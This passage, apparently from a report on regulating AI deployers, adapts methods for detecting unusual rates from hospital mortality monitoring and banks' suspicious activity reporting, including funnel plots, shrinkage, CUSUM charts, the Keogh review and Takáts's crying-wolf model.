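
Even with the right τ, a regulator that tests many companies will find some outliers by chance. Among 200 ordinary insurers, about 10 would fall outside the alert limits, 5 on each side. Spiegelhalter and colleagues criticise the American company HealthGrades on these grounds. It gave hospitals one star or five if they fell outside limits that 10% of ordinary hospitals would fall outside by chance, 5% at each end. Since 10% to 15% of hospitals received one star and a similar share received five, between a third and a half of these ratings were probably due to chance.

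The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted chance of error by the number of companies. With 200 insurers, the 5% limit becomes 0.025%, and a company would need a score of about 3.7 to stand out. This nearly eliminates false alarms, but HQIP considers it too strict because it would miss many true outliers.

The regulator can compromise by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the companies it singles out. It calculates each company's p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the company were ordinary, and ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. To keep the rate below 10% among 200 insurers, it finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than k × 0.10/200, and singles out every insurer up to that rank. If the 20th smallest p-value is below 1%, it can single out at least those 20 insurers.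 Chance alone would put about 2 of 200 ordinary insurers below 1%, so roughly 18 of the 20 should be real outliers.

A false alarm here means only that the difference was due to chance, so a real outlier has not necessarily done anything wrong. HQIP also mentions the argument that no correction is needed because each organisation's result has consequences only for that organisation. This argument is more reasonable if the consequence is only a letter than if the regulator must pay for an inspection each time.

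### Small deployers

Small companies have the opposite problem, because their ratios jump around so much that the highest and lowest in any list are likely to be theirs. Shrinkage deals with this by pulling each ratio towards 1, and pulling harder when the expected count is small. With the same assumptions as before, the estimate is:

1 + (O/E − 1) × τ² / (τ² + 1/E)

With a τ of 0.3, the small insurer's ratio shrinks from 1.5 to 1.13, while deployer A's falls to 1.49. These adjusted ratios are usually better estimates of the true ones. However, if a small insurer suppressed all its flags when 4 were expected, its estimate would be 0.74, which looks fairly ordinary.

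Thomas Louis of Johns Hopkins University defended shrinkage in the discussion as fairer and more stable, but acknowledged that people criticise it for hiding outliers. Spiegelhalter and colleagues preferred to plot the original figures, partly because hospitals would be suspicious of altered ones. A regulator could publish shrunken estimates to keep people from reading too much into a small company's bad year, and use the original counts to look for outliers. It could also combine several years of data, but it would then notice problems later.

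### Watching for changes over time

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, can pick up a problem too small to stand out in any one month. Each month's z-score changes a running total. In the version that Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe for hospitals, the new total C is:

C = max(0, previous C + 2(z − 1))

A month adds to the total only if its score is above 1. The total never falls below 0, so an organisation can't build up credit in good months to offset later bad ones. Common limits are 3 for an alert and 5 for an alarm.

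A regulator looking for suppressed flags would reverse the sign of the scores. If Alder scored −1.5 every month, no single month would trigger an alert. But the running total would rise by 1 a month, reaching the alert limit after three months and the alarm limit after five.

The English system could follow around 200,000 of these charts, covering about 1,200 patient groups in 160 trusts, though it combined some of the smaller groups. Its designers found that keeping false alarms below 10% of all alarms usually led to a p-value limit of about 0.001, so they fixed the limit there, which was easier to explain than a limit that changed with the data. The system produced about 30 alerts a quarter.

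A chart can compare an organisation with its peers or with its own past. Comparing it with its own past requires a reliable baseline. Taunton and Somerset NHS Trust had 37 MRSA cases in 2002–03 and 23 the next year, which became the baseline for its targets. It then had 40, 41 and 38 cases in the following three years and missed its target each time, largely because the baseline count had been low by chance. Hanna Jankowski of York University in Toronto calculated that a baseline should cover at least four years in such cases, but few AI deployers will have records that long from the same model.

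Repeated results help to separate lasting differences from luck. In the May edition of NHS England's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026), 9 of 118 trusts had more deaths than expected, 4 of them for the second year running. The August edition (2026) lists 11 such trusts, 5 of them repeats. Of the 8 trusts with unusually few deaths in August, 7 had also had unusually few a year earlier. Chance alone would rarely produce so many repeats, which could instead reflect lasting differences in patients or record-keeping. The number of trusts with more deaths than expected rose from 9 to 11 between two editions whose reporting years overlap by nine months, so some trusts must be close to the threshold.

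### Choosing the peer group

All these calculations depend on which companies the regulator compares. Suppose ten insurers use one vendor's model and ten use another's, and all twenty do the same work and have the same flag rate. If the first vendor releases an update that doubles its customers' flags, their ratios rise to 1.33 and the other ten insurers' ratios fall to 0.67, although no insurer has changed its conduct. The regulator could avoid this by comparing only insurers that run the same version. It could also check whether several companies' charts jumped on the same date, which would suggest that the developer caused the change rather than any of its customers.

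Narrower groups contain fewer companies, and one of them may dominate the average. Suppose a market leader handles 70% of all claims and has suppressed half its flags, so its rate is 0.5% while its honest competitors' is 1%. The average across all claims is 0.65%. The leader's ratio to that average is 0.77, which looks only slightly low, while each honest competitor's is 1.54, which looks much too high. HQIP suggests comparing each organisation with all the others, and notes that this matters most when there are few of them. The leader's ratio would then fall to 0.5, which is more suspicious, but the competitors' ratios would still look too high because the leader would remain in their averages.

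With only five or six companies, the regulator also can't estimate τ with much confidence. Axel Gandy and Jan Terje Kvaløy showed in the discussion of the hospital methods that errors in estimating the average and spread can produce too many false alarms, especially for large organisations. A regulator in such a market may do better to read samples of each company's flags than to calculate z-scores.

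Peers can also affect one another's figures. *A test for monitoring under- and overtreatment in Dutch hospitals* (Lenz and Oberski, 2017) used insurance claims for 1.8 million patients to compare how readily 89 hospitals treated people for various conditions. A hospital could seem to treat too few patients because a specialised clinic nearby attracted them. Some hospitals also gave similar patients different diagnoses, so Lenz and Oberski merged those categories. They discussed the results with the hospitals and did not take them as proof of bad care.

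Their method could not detect overtreatment common to all the hospitals, whatever the value of τ. Similarly, if every insurer in a state told its AI system to stop questioning denials, a regulator would need a standard from outside the group to notice, such as flag rates in another state, the same insurers' rates from before the change, or the number of denials that courts overturned.

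## Whether unusual death rates found bad hospitals

A funnel plot can show that a hospital's death rate is unusual, but someone has to examine the care itself to learn whether it is bad. Investigators who visited English hospitals because of their high death rates found a lot of bad care. But when researchers compared death rates and similar figures with independent evidence from many hospitals, the figures were poor at identifying the worst hospitals.

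### Mid Staffordshire and the Keogh review

In 2007 a group at Imperial College London began alerting NHS trusts when unusually many of their patients with a particular condition died. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, a paper by members of the group, the alerts were critical in triggering the first investigation of Stafford Hospital, part of the Mid Staffordshire trust. The investigators found severe failings in emergency care. A public inquiry followed, and in February 2013 the government asked Bruce Keogh, the medical director of the NHS in England, to look into other hospitals with persistently high death rates.

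*Review into the quality of care and treatment* (Keogh, 2013) covers 14 trusts that had been outliers for two years running on either the HSMR or the SHMI. Teams of about 15 to 20 people, including doctors, student nurses and patients, observed each trust for two or three days and later returned unannounced. They found problems at all 14, some so urgent that the trusts had to act at once, for example by closing operating theatres. As the government announced in *Jeremy Hunt sets out plans to tackle mediocrity and inadequate leadership*, 11 of the trusts went into "special measures", a status for trusts whose managers can't fix serious problems alone.

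Many of the 14 had passed earlier inspections, so the death rates led investigators to problems that previous inspectors had missed. Data collected before the visits suggested no particular problem with nurse numbers at eight of the trusts, but the visiting teams often found too few nurses on the wards.

However, the teams visited no trusts with ordinary death rates, so the review can't show that the 14 were worse than the rest. Later inspections by the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which replaced the Healthcare Commission, give a rough idea of what the teams might have found elsewhere. *Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) examined 103 inspections of hospital trusts from 2013 to 2015. About four fifths ended in one of the two lower ratings, "requires improvement" or "inadequate", and only about one in ten found no area that required improvement. If Keogh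 had picked 14 trusts at random from a group like this, there would have been roughly a one in four chance that all of them had at least one area that required improvement. The problems he found at all 14 are therefore only weak evidence that death rates identify bad hospitals.

The number of trusts in special measures is better evidence. Of Keogh's 14 trusts, 11 went into special measures, whereas 13 of the 103 inspections ended in a rating of "inadequate". The comparison is rough, because different people applied different standards and Keogh's teams knew they were visiting hospitals with high death rates. But the gap is large, so persistently high ratios may help identify some of the worst trusts.

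If so, a regulator that used only one ratio would have missed every trust the other identified, because Keogh reports that the HSMR and the SHMI produced completely different lists of outliers. He concludes that poor care doesn't necessarily show up in death rates and that the CQC should use a broader set of triggers for its inspections.

Some American researchers did include a comparison group. *Explaining Variations in Hospital Death Rates*, from the research organisation RAND, compared hospitals targeted for their high death rates with all others in four states. The targeted hospitals had between 5.0 and 10.9 more deaths per 100 admissions, but chance could have produced 56% to 82% of that excess. The quality of care recorded in patients' notes did not explain the rest. *Hospital inpatient mortality. Is it a predictor of quality?* found slightly more support for death rates as a measure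 of quality. Hospitals with high rates treated sicker patients but might also have given poorer care, and the researchers wanted confirmation before anyone used death rates to screen hospitals.

### Rereading the records of patients who died

Keogh also commissioned a direct test of the ratios. For *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (2015), Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues recruited 67 experienced doctors to review the records of 3,400 patients who had died, 100 from each of 34 English trusts chosen at random from across the range of HSMRs. The doctors judged 123 of the deaths (3.6%) avoidable, meaning they thought it more than 50% likely that better care would have prevented them.

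If bad care causes high ratios, avoidable deaths should make up a larger share of all deaths at trusts with higher ratios, but the share barely rose with the ratio. For every 10-point rise in the HSMR, the share of deaths that were avoidable rose by 0.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 0.7). The estimate for the SHMI was also 0.3 (−0.3 to 1.0).

A study of this size could have missed a modest association. Hogan and colleagues considered a coefficient of 0.5 clinically important, but they calculated that with 34 trusts they had an 80% chance of detecting an association only if the coefficient was at least 1.4. The interval for the HSMR includes 0.5, so they couldn't rule out a clinically important association. They still wrote that a larger study would be unlikely to find one, which goes further than their data.

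But the study was large enough to reject the much stronger claim that most of the extra deaths at hospitals with high ratios are avoidable. Suppose a trust with a ratio of 100 has 100 deaths, of which 3.6 are avoidable. A trust with the same patients and a ratio of 110 would have 110 deaths. If bad care caused all ten extra deaths, 13.6 of the 110 would be avoidable, or 12.4%, and the coefficient would be almost 9. The table shows what the study's much smaller coefficients would imply.

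| Coefficient for the HSMR | Avoidable share of deaths at a ratio of 110 | Avoidable deaths among the ten extra |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (bottom of the interval) | 3.4% | 0.1 |
| 0.3 (estimate) | 3.9% | 0.7 |
| 0.7 (top of the interval) | 4.3% | 1.1 |

Even at the top of the interval, bad care would account for only about one in nine excess deaths. Newspapers and politicians who treat excess deaths as a count of victims are therefore seriously mistaken. Keogh called the practice "clinically meaningless and academically reckless".

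These figures depend on the doctors' judgment, which was not very consistent. When two doctors reviewed the same records, their agreement scored 0.45 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. If the doctors recognised only half of the avoidable deaths at every trust, the true coefficient would be 0.6 rather than 0.3. But they could easily have looked up a trust's ratio, or known its reputation, and judged its care more harshly as a result, which would have exaggerated the association.

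*The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017) shows how difficult it is to judge whether a death was preventable. Four doctors rated each of 480 deaths at an Ottawa hospital on a similar scale. The reliability of a single doctor's rating was only 0.14, though the average of four doctors reached 0.68. A statistical model put 8.4% of the deaths in a "possibly preventable" group, but a doctor had an even chance of giving a death in that group the lowest rating. Only four of the patients would probably have been alive three months later if the hospital had treated them without error.

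### Why a few avoidable deaths barely move the ratio

Even perfect reviewers might have found a weak association, because so few deaths are avoidable. Kobewka and colleagues cite a modelling study which found that the HSMR would be a poor guide to preventable deaths if they made up less than 15% of all deaths.

To see how the model works, suppose 6% of deaths are preventable and hospitals' rates of preventable death typically differ from the average by 40%. Preventable deaths then make hospitals' overall death rates differ from the average by 40% of 6%, or 2.4%. Before adjustment, overall death rates typically differ from the average by about 20%. Adjusting for case-mix removes about 80% of the variance, which leaves a typical difference of about 9%. Variance is the square of the typical difference, so preventable deaths account for about (2.4/9)², or 7%, of the variance in the adjusted ratio.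 The rest comes from other causes, such as unrecorded illness and chance.

If a regulator investigated the 2.5% of hospitals with the highest ratios, at most 9% of them would then be among the 2.5% with the most preventable deaths. This is better than picking hospitals at random, but at least ten of every eleven warnings would be false. If 15% of deaths were preventable, the share of correct warnings could rise to 30%.

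The 40% figure, which comes from Dutch data on medical errors rather than deaths, is the least certain of these assumptions. The ratio would work better if hospitals differed far more than this in preventable deaths. It might still identify a terrible hospital, a possibility that Kobewka and colleagues also leave open.

### Predictive value

The 9% is a positive predictive value, the share of flagged organisations that really have the problem. It depends on how common the problem is as well as how good the test is.

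Hofer and Hayward simulated death rates at 190 hospitals to estimate this value. They assumed that 25% of deaths were preventable at poor hospitals and 5% at average ones. When 10% of the hospitals were poor, only 52% of the hospitals with significantly raised ratios were poor, and 65% of the poor hospitals did not have a raised ratio. For 1,000 hospitals, the results are roughly as follows.

| | Raised ratio | No raised ratio | Total |
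|---|---|---|---|
| Poor hospitals | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| Other hospitals | 32 | 868 | 900 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

A raised ratio is a reasonable basis for choosing which hospitals to inspect. Inspectors who visited the 67 hospitals with raised ratios would find a poor one more than half the time, compared with one time in ten if they chose at random. But a raised ratio doesn't prove that a hospital's care is poor, since 32 of the 67 don't provide poor care. A normal ratio is also weak evidence of good care, because 7% of the hospitals without a raised ratio are poor, not much less than the 10% among all hospitals.

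The test's positive predictive value falls if poor hospitals are rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 were poor and the test worked equally well, it would pick out 3 or 4 of them along with about 35 others, for a value of 9%. A regulator of AI deployers won't know in advance how many are misbehaving, so it won't know how much to trust an unusual rate.

The simulation also makes bad hospitals easier to detect with the ratio by giving them five times the usual share of preventable deaths, which is probably a larger gap than most real hospitals show.

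### Risk scores and later inspections

The CQC's Intelligent Monitoring system, introduced in 2013, allowed a test with real hospitals. It combined about 150 indicators into a risk score for each trust, including death rates, waiting times, staff surveys and the share of staff vaccinated against flu. Each indicator added 0, 1 or 2 points, with equal weight. Because the CQC had decided to inspect every trust whatever its score, Griffiths and colleagues could compare the scores with inspectors' later findings at both high-risk and low-risk trusts.

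| Risk score | Trusts rated in the lower two categories | Trusts rated "good" or "outstanding" | Share in the lower two |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 39 | 11 | 78% |
| Low | 43 | 10 | 81% |

The scores classified 49 of the 103 trusts correctly, or 47.6%. The figure is this low partly because most trusts were doing badly, so any system that called half of them low-risk would have been wrong about many. But the last column also shows that the scores did not pick out the bad trusts, since trusts with low scores were slightly more likely to get a poor rating than trusts with high ones.

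The scores did a little better at finding the worst trusts. Of the 27 in the highest of six risk bands, 6 (22%) turned out to be "inadequate", compared with 7 (9%) of the other 76. Inspecting the top band first would have made each of those visits about 1.8 times as likely to find an inadequate trust as choosing at random, though this difference could be due to chance. It would also have left more than half of the inadequate trusts for later.

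In *Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?*, Allen, Walshe and colleagues (2019) tested whether the CQC's indicators would predict its ratings better if a statistical model chose the weight of each one. They fitted the model to the first half of the trusts that the CQC rated and used it to predict the ratings of the second half. The model got every rating right in the first half but only 24% in the second, one percentage point better than chance.

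The perfect score in the first half is a warning sign, because the model had 57 indicators and only about 60 trusts to learn from. It could fit those trusts' ratings without learning anything useful about other trusts. A simpler model might have done better on the second half, although Allen and colleagues also tried machine learning and found nothing useful. An AI regulator with 50 deployers and 40 statistics about each could easily make the same mistake. It should test any formula on deployers it did not use to build the formula.

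Neither study isolates death rates, and both treat the inspectors' ratings as correct. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings might be unreliable, or that inspectors and indicators might measure different things. The Healthcare Commission's earlier screening had seemed more successful, but its comparison with randomly chosen trusts was open to question.

### The argument over Mid Staffordshire

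Mid Staffordshire remains the strongest example for supporters of monitoring death rates. Lilford and Pronovost (2010), in *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance*, accepted that the trust was not blameless but still called judging hospitals by death rates a bad idea. They argued that other hospitals might have looked equally deficient if examined as thoroughly. Many people gave damning evidence to the Mid Staffordshire inquiry, but the trust had not been an outlier in the regular national patient survey.

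Mid Staffordshire is only one case in which a high death rate identified a bad hospital, so it can't settle this disagreement. To calculate the test's positive predictive value, one also needs to know how many hospitals with high death rates were good. To find out how many bad hospitals the test missed, one has to examine some with ordinary death rates.

Lilford and Pronovost also thought a figure for a whole hospital was the wrong measure. Care varies more within hospitals than between them, so an excellent heart unit can hide a dangerous maternity ward. Managers also can't tell from a high ratio what to fix. Lilford and Pronovost preferred to check whether staff follow good practice, for example by giving patients anticoagulants before a hip replacement. If staff don't, the remedy is obvious. The two would still use death rates for a few high-risk procedures that depend heavily on skill,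 such as heart surgery.

They objected to using death rates even to decide whom to investigate, at least when the result is a public inquiry. They argued that such an inquiry is itself a punishment, and that investigators who expect to find faults usually will. This objection is much weaker when the investigator only makes a quiet request for records.

Defenders reply that the ratios are meant for screening, and that narrower alerts avoid some of the problems with hospital-wide figures. Their best evidence comes from *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018), which followed up the Imperial College alerts. Each alert concerns one of 122 diagnoses or procedures, such as sepsis, so a trust knows which records to read. The CQC asked trusts to investigate 154 of the alerts sent between 2011 and 2013. The trusts found care they could improve in 69%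 of these cases and errors in how they had coded patients' records in half. In 25%, they thought failings in care might have affected what happened to patients.

The 69% is weak evidence that the alerts found worse care, because almost any hospital that rereads two dozen records of dead patients will find something to improve. Nobody made hospitals without alerts do the same, and Cecil and colleagues acknowledge that only such a comparison could show whether the alerts find worse care. The trusts also investigated themselves. They found deficient care in only 52% of cases where a second alert for the same condition came within a year, compared with 75% of single alerts, even though a repeated alert should be stronger evidence of a lasting problem.

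Several of the study's authors belong to the group that produces the alerts, and they brought in outside researchers to reduce the risk of bias. They also criticised an earlier study of ten trusts by Hogan's team for its narrow definition of a preventable death and its lack of statistical power. The larger study partly addresses the lack of power. It also included an analysis with a broader definition, which counted deaths with only slight evidence of avoidability. The coefficient doubled to 0.6, but the interval widened to between −0.2 and 1.5, so the result was still inconclusive.

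Research since 2020 has not fixed the flaws in the hospital-wide ratio. In *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?*, Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer (2021) set out five requirements for a fair measure, including that hospitals with equal death rates in every group of patients should get equal ratings. The ratio can't meet this requirement, since the two imaginary hospitals had ratios of 136 and 61 despite identical care. Dutch hospitals must still report the ratio, according to *On the correlation between outcome indicators and the structure and process indicators*.

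Alternatives to death rates have problems too. Aspberg, Kahan and Johansson (2024), in *Lack of associations between hospital rating and outcomes in patients*, compared Swedish hospitals' scores in a national quality register for heart attacks and related conditions with their patients' outcomes. Hospitals with better scores did not have lower death rates, so the scores, the death rates, or both must be a poor measure of how well these hospitals treat people.

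### Sorting AI flags by reason

Counts of AI flags may have the same weakness as hospital death rates, since most flags probably have nothing to do with misconduct. A regulator could count only the flags that concern the deployer's own conduct, much as Lilford and Pronovost would count specific failures instead of all deaths.

In this invented example, a typical insurer's AI system flags 560 of 100,000 claims. Only 20 of these flags, or 3.6%, are objections to the insurer's own instructions. A second insurer gives twice as many improper instructions but is otherwise the same. The scores again allow for ordinary differences between insurers, with a τ of 0.3.

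| | Typical insurer | Second insurer | Second insurer's z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flags | 560 | 580 | 0.1 |
| Objections to the insurer's instructions | 20 | 40 | 2.7 |

The doubling doesn't show in the total, but it is large enough for an alert when the regulator counts the objections separately. This requires sorting the flags accurately. If 5% of the other 540 flags at each insurer were miscounted as objections, the counts of objections would be 47 and 67, and the second insurer's score would fall to 1.3, too low for an alert. Doctors reading complete medical records often disagreed about which deaths were avoidable, so staff reading short log entries may well disagree about which flags are objections.

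Deployers may also differ more than hospitals do. Few hospitals have ten times the usual rate of avoidable deaths, but a crooked insurer might easily give ten times as many improper instructions as an honest one. In this example, that would mean 200 objections and 740 flags in total. The total would be 32% above normal but score only about 1.1, while the objections alone would score 24.

Sorted counts don't help if the deployer has stopped its system from objecting. Keogh thought people should worry about a hospital with few complaints, and they should also worry about an insurer whose system has never objected to an instruction.

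Reading a few flags from each deployer cannot replace counting them. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, criticised a government plan to rank English hospitals by reviewing 2,000 deaths a year. With about 160 hospitals and 5% of deaths preventable, reviewers would find, on average, less than one preventable death per hospital. Even if half of the reviewed deaths were preventable, chance alone would make some hospitals look more than five times as bad as others. A regulator that read 13 flags from each of 160 deployers could learn what kinds of problems the systems were flagging across the industry, but samples that small would not show which deployers were worst.

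## What banks' suspicious activity reports show about high and low volumes

Suspicious activity reports (SARs) resemble AI flags more closely than hospital deaths do, because the bank that supervisors judge also decides what to report. Financial firms in the United States filed over 4.1 million SARs in 2025, more than 11,000 a day. The firms send these reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which passes them on to law enforcement agencies.

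Financial firms in the United States filed over 4.1 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in 2025, more than 11,000 a day. Firms send the reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which passes them on to law enforcement agencies.

### From an alert to a report

US bank examiners work from a manual by the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which represents the banking regulators. One chapter, *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, divides the process into five steps, each of which has a rough equivalent at an AI deployer.

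| Step | At a bank | At an insurer that uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Software or an employee notices unusual activity | The system flags a suspicious invoice |
| Managing the alert | Staff look into the customer and the transaction | A claims handler reads the file |
| Decision | The bank decides whether to file a SAR | The insurer decides whether to tell the authorities |
| Filing | The bank writes the SAR and sends it to FinCEN | The insurer sends an external report |
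| Follow-up | The bank keeps watching and files again if the activity continues | The insurer watches the claimant's later claims |

The bank controls every step, including the first, because its managers set the thresholds for alerts. FFIEC gives the example of a filter that flags only customers who handle more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Banks must report cash transactions of that size, so launderers often split their money into deposits slightly below the limit, which the filter would miss. A second bank with the same customers and a filter for deposits between $7,000 and $10,000 would get many more alerts.

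US law requires a bank to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that transactions of $5,000 or more may involve money laundering or other illegal activity. The law also protects banks from civil liability for the reports they make, so a bank loses little except staff time by filing an unnecessary one. It can be fined for failing to file a required one.

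SARs are most comparable to AI systems' flags about users, since most SARs concern a bank's customers. Banks must also report crimes by their own insiders, whatever the amount involved, but a low number of SARs is mainly a sign of carelessness about other people's crimes.

### What US examiners may conclude from a volume

Before an inspection, examiners download the suspicious activity reports (SARs) a bank has filed, partly to count them and to choose accounts for testing. According to FFIEC's *Risk-Focused BSA/AML Supervision* (Bank Secrecy Act/anti-money laundering), the federal banking agencies have no target volumes or quotas for SARs, and examiners "should not criticize a bank solely because the number of SARs" is lower than at peer banks. But they should consider significant changes in the volume or nature of a bank's filings and assess the possible reasons.

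An earlier statement, reproduced in BankersOnline's *FinCEN & Regulatory Agencies Respond to Industry Forum Comments* (2004), was more open about comparing banks with each other. The agencies wrote that a large gap from the peer average, or from the bank's own past, was "not supportive of any inference or conclusion standing alone" but would warrant further review. An AI regulator would likewise need to treat an unusual rate as a reason for review rather than as proof.

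The agencies made the statement because bankers had complained. The American Bankers Association had reported concern in the industry that examiners were criticising banks for filing too few reports. The agencies replied that they knew of no specific case. Neither side offered figures, so it is hard to tell how often examiners broke the rule. But a bank that believes examiners criticise low filing will file more reports, even if it is mistaken.

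The current rule is better at catching a bank whose reporting collapses than one that has always reported too little. Suppose two banks each have enough suspicious activity to warrant about 1,200 SARs a year. One drops from 1,200 to 300 after it replaces its software, and examiners ask why. The other has filed 300 every year for a decade, so examiners see no change to ask about. Only a comparison with its peers, or a review of its unreported transactions, would reveal the problem. FFIEC similarly warns banks that a customer's account history can mislead if the activity was never normal for that type of account.

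### How fines can make reports less useful

The examiners' rule deals with banks that file too few SARs. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), the economist Előd Takáts shows how banks might come to file too many. In his model, a bank can pay to monitor each transaction and receive a high or low signal of whether it is money laundering. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, because a short form can't convey everything the bank knows. It then decides how hard to investigate.

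If the government proves that a transaction the bank did not report involved money laundering, it fines the bank. It does not penalize banks for reporting innocent customers, as one bank did with Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate.

A bank that has seen the signal files a report if the fine it expects for silence exceeds the cost of filing. Let p be the chance that the transaction is laundering, given the signal. Let I be the chance that the government uncovers laundering in an unreported transaction, F the fine, and c the cost of a report. The bank reports if pIF > c, or:

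p > c / (I × F)

The right-hand side is the bank's threshold. If the fine becomes ten times as large, the bank will report transactions that are a tenth as likely to be laundering.

This example uses invented numbers and Takáts's formulas. Of 100,000 transactions, 1,000 are laundering. The bank gets a high or low signal about each transaction, and the signal is right 90% of the time. It is high for 10,800 transactions, of which 900 (8.3%) are laundering, and low for 89,200, of which 100 (0.11%) are. Monitoring costs $5 a transaction and a report costs $100. The government investigates in proportion to the chance of finding laundering. It uncovers the truth about 75% of transactions that have an 8.3% chance of being laundering, 9% of those with a 1% chance and 1% of those with a 0.11% chance.

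| | Fine of $10,000 | Fine of $1 million | Fine of $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bank does | Doesn't monitor | Reports high signals | Reports everything |
| Reports | 0 | 10,800 | 100,000 |
| Share of reports that concern laundering | – | 8.3% | 1% |
| Launderers prosecuted, out of 1,000 | 90 | 676 | 90 |

With a fine of $1 million, the bank's threshold is about 1%, so it reports only the high signals. With a fine of $10 million, the threshold is about 0.1%, so it reports the low signals too. The bank then files more than nine times as many reports, but the government can't use them to decide where to look. Prosecutions fall to what they were when the bank didn't monitor.

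The collapse is so sudden because the signal has only two values. A real bank has many degrees of suspicion, so its reports would lose value more gradually as it lowered its threshold for reporting.

In Takáts's model, the government investigates more when laundering becomes more harmful, so a bank that doesn't report is more likely to be caught, and the same fine gives it a stronger incentive to report. If the chance of discovery doubled, a fine of $5 million would have the effect that $10 million had before. Takáts concludes that fines on banks should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, and that raising them in the Patriot Act of 2001 may have been a mistake.

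Takáts's main remedy is to lower excessive fines. He also suggests a period without fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. In the example, a $100 fee would double the cost of reporting and raise the largest fine that doesn't cause over-reporting from about $8.8 million to $17.7 million. The bank would then go back to reporting only high signals, even with a fine of $10 million. The government could return the money to the industry, since the fee is meant to make banks think before filing. He kept both the lower fines and the fees in the version he published five years later (Takáts 2011).

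The model assumes that banks are honest informants who respond to costs. It applies less well to a bank that profits from its criminal customers and wants to hide them, and a lower fine could be the wrong remedy there.

It also depends on reports being only yes or no. If a bank could credibly say how suspicious it was, investigators could read the strongest reports first, and the weak ones would do less damage. AI deployers might have an advantage because a log can record the reason for a flag and the system's confidence. But a regulator that fines deployers for every problem their systems miss, and never for pointless flags, would still encourage them to flag trivia.

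### The American evidence for crying wolf

Takáts found that US figures from 1996 to 2004 fitted his theory. Fines and restitution for laundering offences rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. FinCEN's own fines for neglecting SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Annual SAR filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in 1997–2000 and by about 45,000 a year in 2001–2004. Yet federal laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined.

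In 2005 FinCEN warned that financial institutions seemed increasingly convinced they could avoid trouble by filing more reports, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". It called this defensive filing.

This evidence is suggestive but weak. It consists of a few annual totals for one country, and many things besides the quality of SARs affect the number of prosecutions. For example, prosecutors may have had other priorities after the September 2001 attacks. The count includes only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so it excludes cases in which a SAR helped to convict someone of a worse crime. The timing also weakens the evidence, because prosecutions peaked three years before FinCEN issued its first fine for neglecting SARs.

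Takáts also had to assume that the amount of money laundering, which nobody can measure well, stayed roughly constant. His theory is about the quality of individual reports, but he had no data on it. He described the evidence as scattered and offered his remedies as suggestions for debate.

### Predicting how many reports a bank should file

Gara and Pauselli (2020), in *Looking at ‘Crying Wolf’ from a Different Perspective*, tried to identify Italian banks that report too much or too little. Banks in Italy send their reports, known there as suspicious transaction reports, to the Unità di Informazione Finanziaria (UIF), the national financial intelligence unit. The researchers predicted how many reports each bank would file from each province where it operated, using the bank's activity there, the local risk of money laundering and the state of the local economy. A bank that files far fewer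 reports than predicted may be overlooking crime, while one that files far more may be reporting defensively.

This is the same idea as a standardised ratio, with the prediction as the expected count. Comparing banks by province is fairer to a bank with branches where there is a lot of laundering. It could also show that a bank reports normally in most provinces but hardly at all in one.

Gara and Pauselli used a negative binomial model, a standard method for counts that vary more than chance would produce. The usual form of the model gives a count with an average of E a variance of E + τ²E². Dividing by E² gives 1/E + τ², which is the allowance for overdispersion in the z-scores for AI deployers. Suppose the model predicts 40 reports from a bank in one province and the bank files 12. If chance were the only source of variation, the bank's score would be −4.4. With a τ of 0.3, it is −2.1,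 which is low enough for an alert but not an alarm.

An earlier version of the model, fitted to 2011 data, gave each Italian bank a single compliance score. The scores of 736 banks ranged from −3.3 to 14.5, with a median of −0.6 (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019, *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*). The highest score is much further from the median than the lowest, so over-reporters are easier to spot than under-reporters, as they would be with AI flag rates.

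Gara and Pauselli recommend using the model to choose which banks to inspect. They also conclude that Italian banks don't necessarily file too many reports. But a bank's number of reports could also differ from the prediction because of something the model leaves out, such as unusual customers.

The best test would be whether inspectors found more failures at banks with low scores. Gara and colleagues had both the scores and the results of 325 inspections in 2012 and 2013, but they used the scores only as a control in a different analysis and did not report this comparison. It would have been a fairer test because the authorities had not used the scores to choose which banks to inspect. The average score was almost the same for inspected banks (−0.36) as for the others (−0.39), so inspectors were evidently not singling out under-reporters, at least by the model's definition.

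### What inspections did to Italian banks' reports

A different analysis examined what happens to a bank's reporting after an inspection. If Takáts's worry applied to Italy, pressure from the authorities would lead banks to file many extra reports of little value.

Simple averages exaggerate how much inspections increase reporting. Inspected banks filed an average of 22 reports a quarter before their inspection and 40 afterwards, an increase of 82%. But a few very large banks dominate these averages, and reporting could have changed for other reasons. Gara and colleagues therefore compared the change at each inspected bank, from the quarter before the inspection to the quarter after, with the change at uninspected banks. They gave more weight to uninspected banks that resembled the inspected ones in size, region, type and earlier reporting. They estimated that an inspection led to about 3.6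 extra reports a quarter, 18% of the average for all banks.

The average is about 20 reports a quarter, but the median is 2, so the 18% doesn't describe a typical small bank. Larger banks reacted more strongly. Nearly all of the effect seems to come from inspections that led to action by the authorities, such as a reprimand or a proposed fine. When no action followed, reporting changed little, perhaps because the bank took that as approval.

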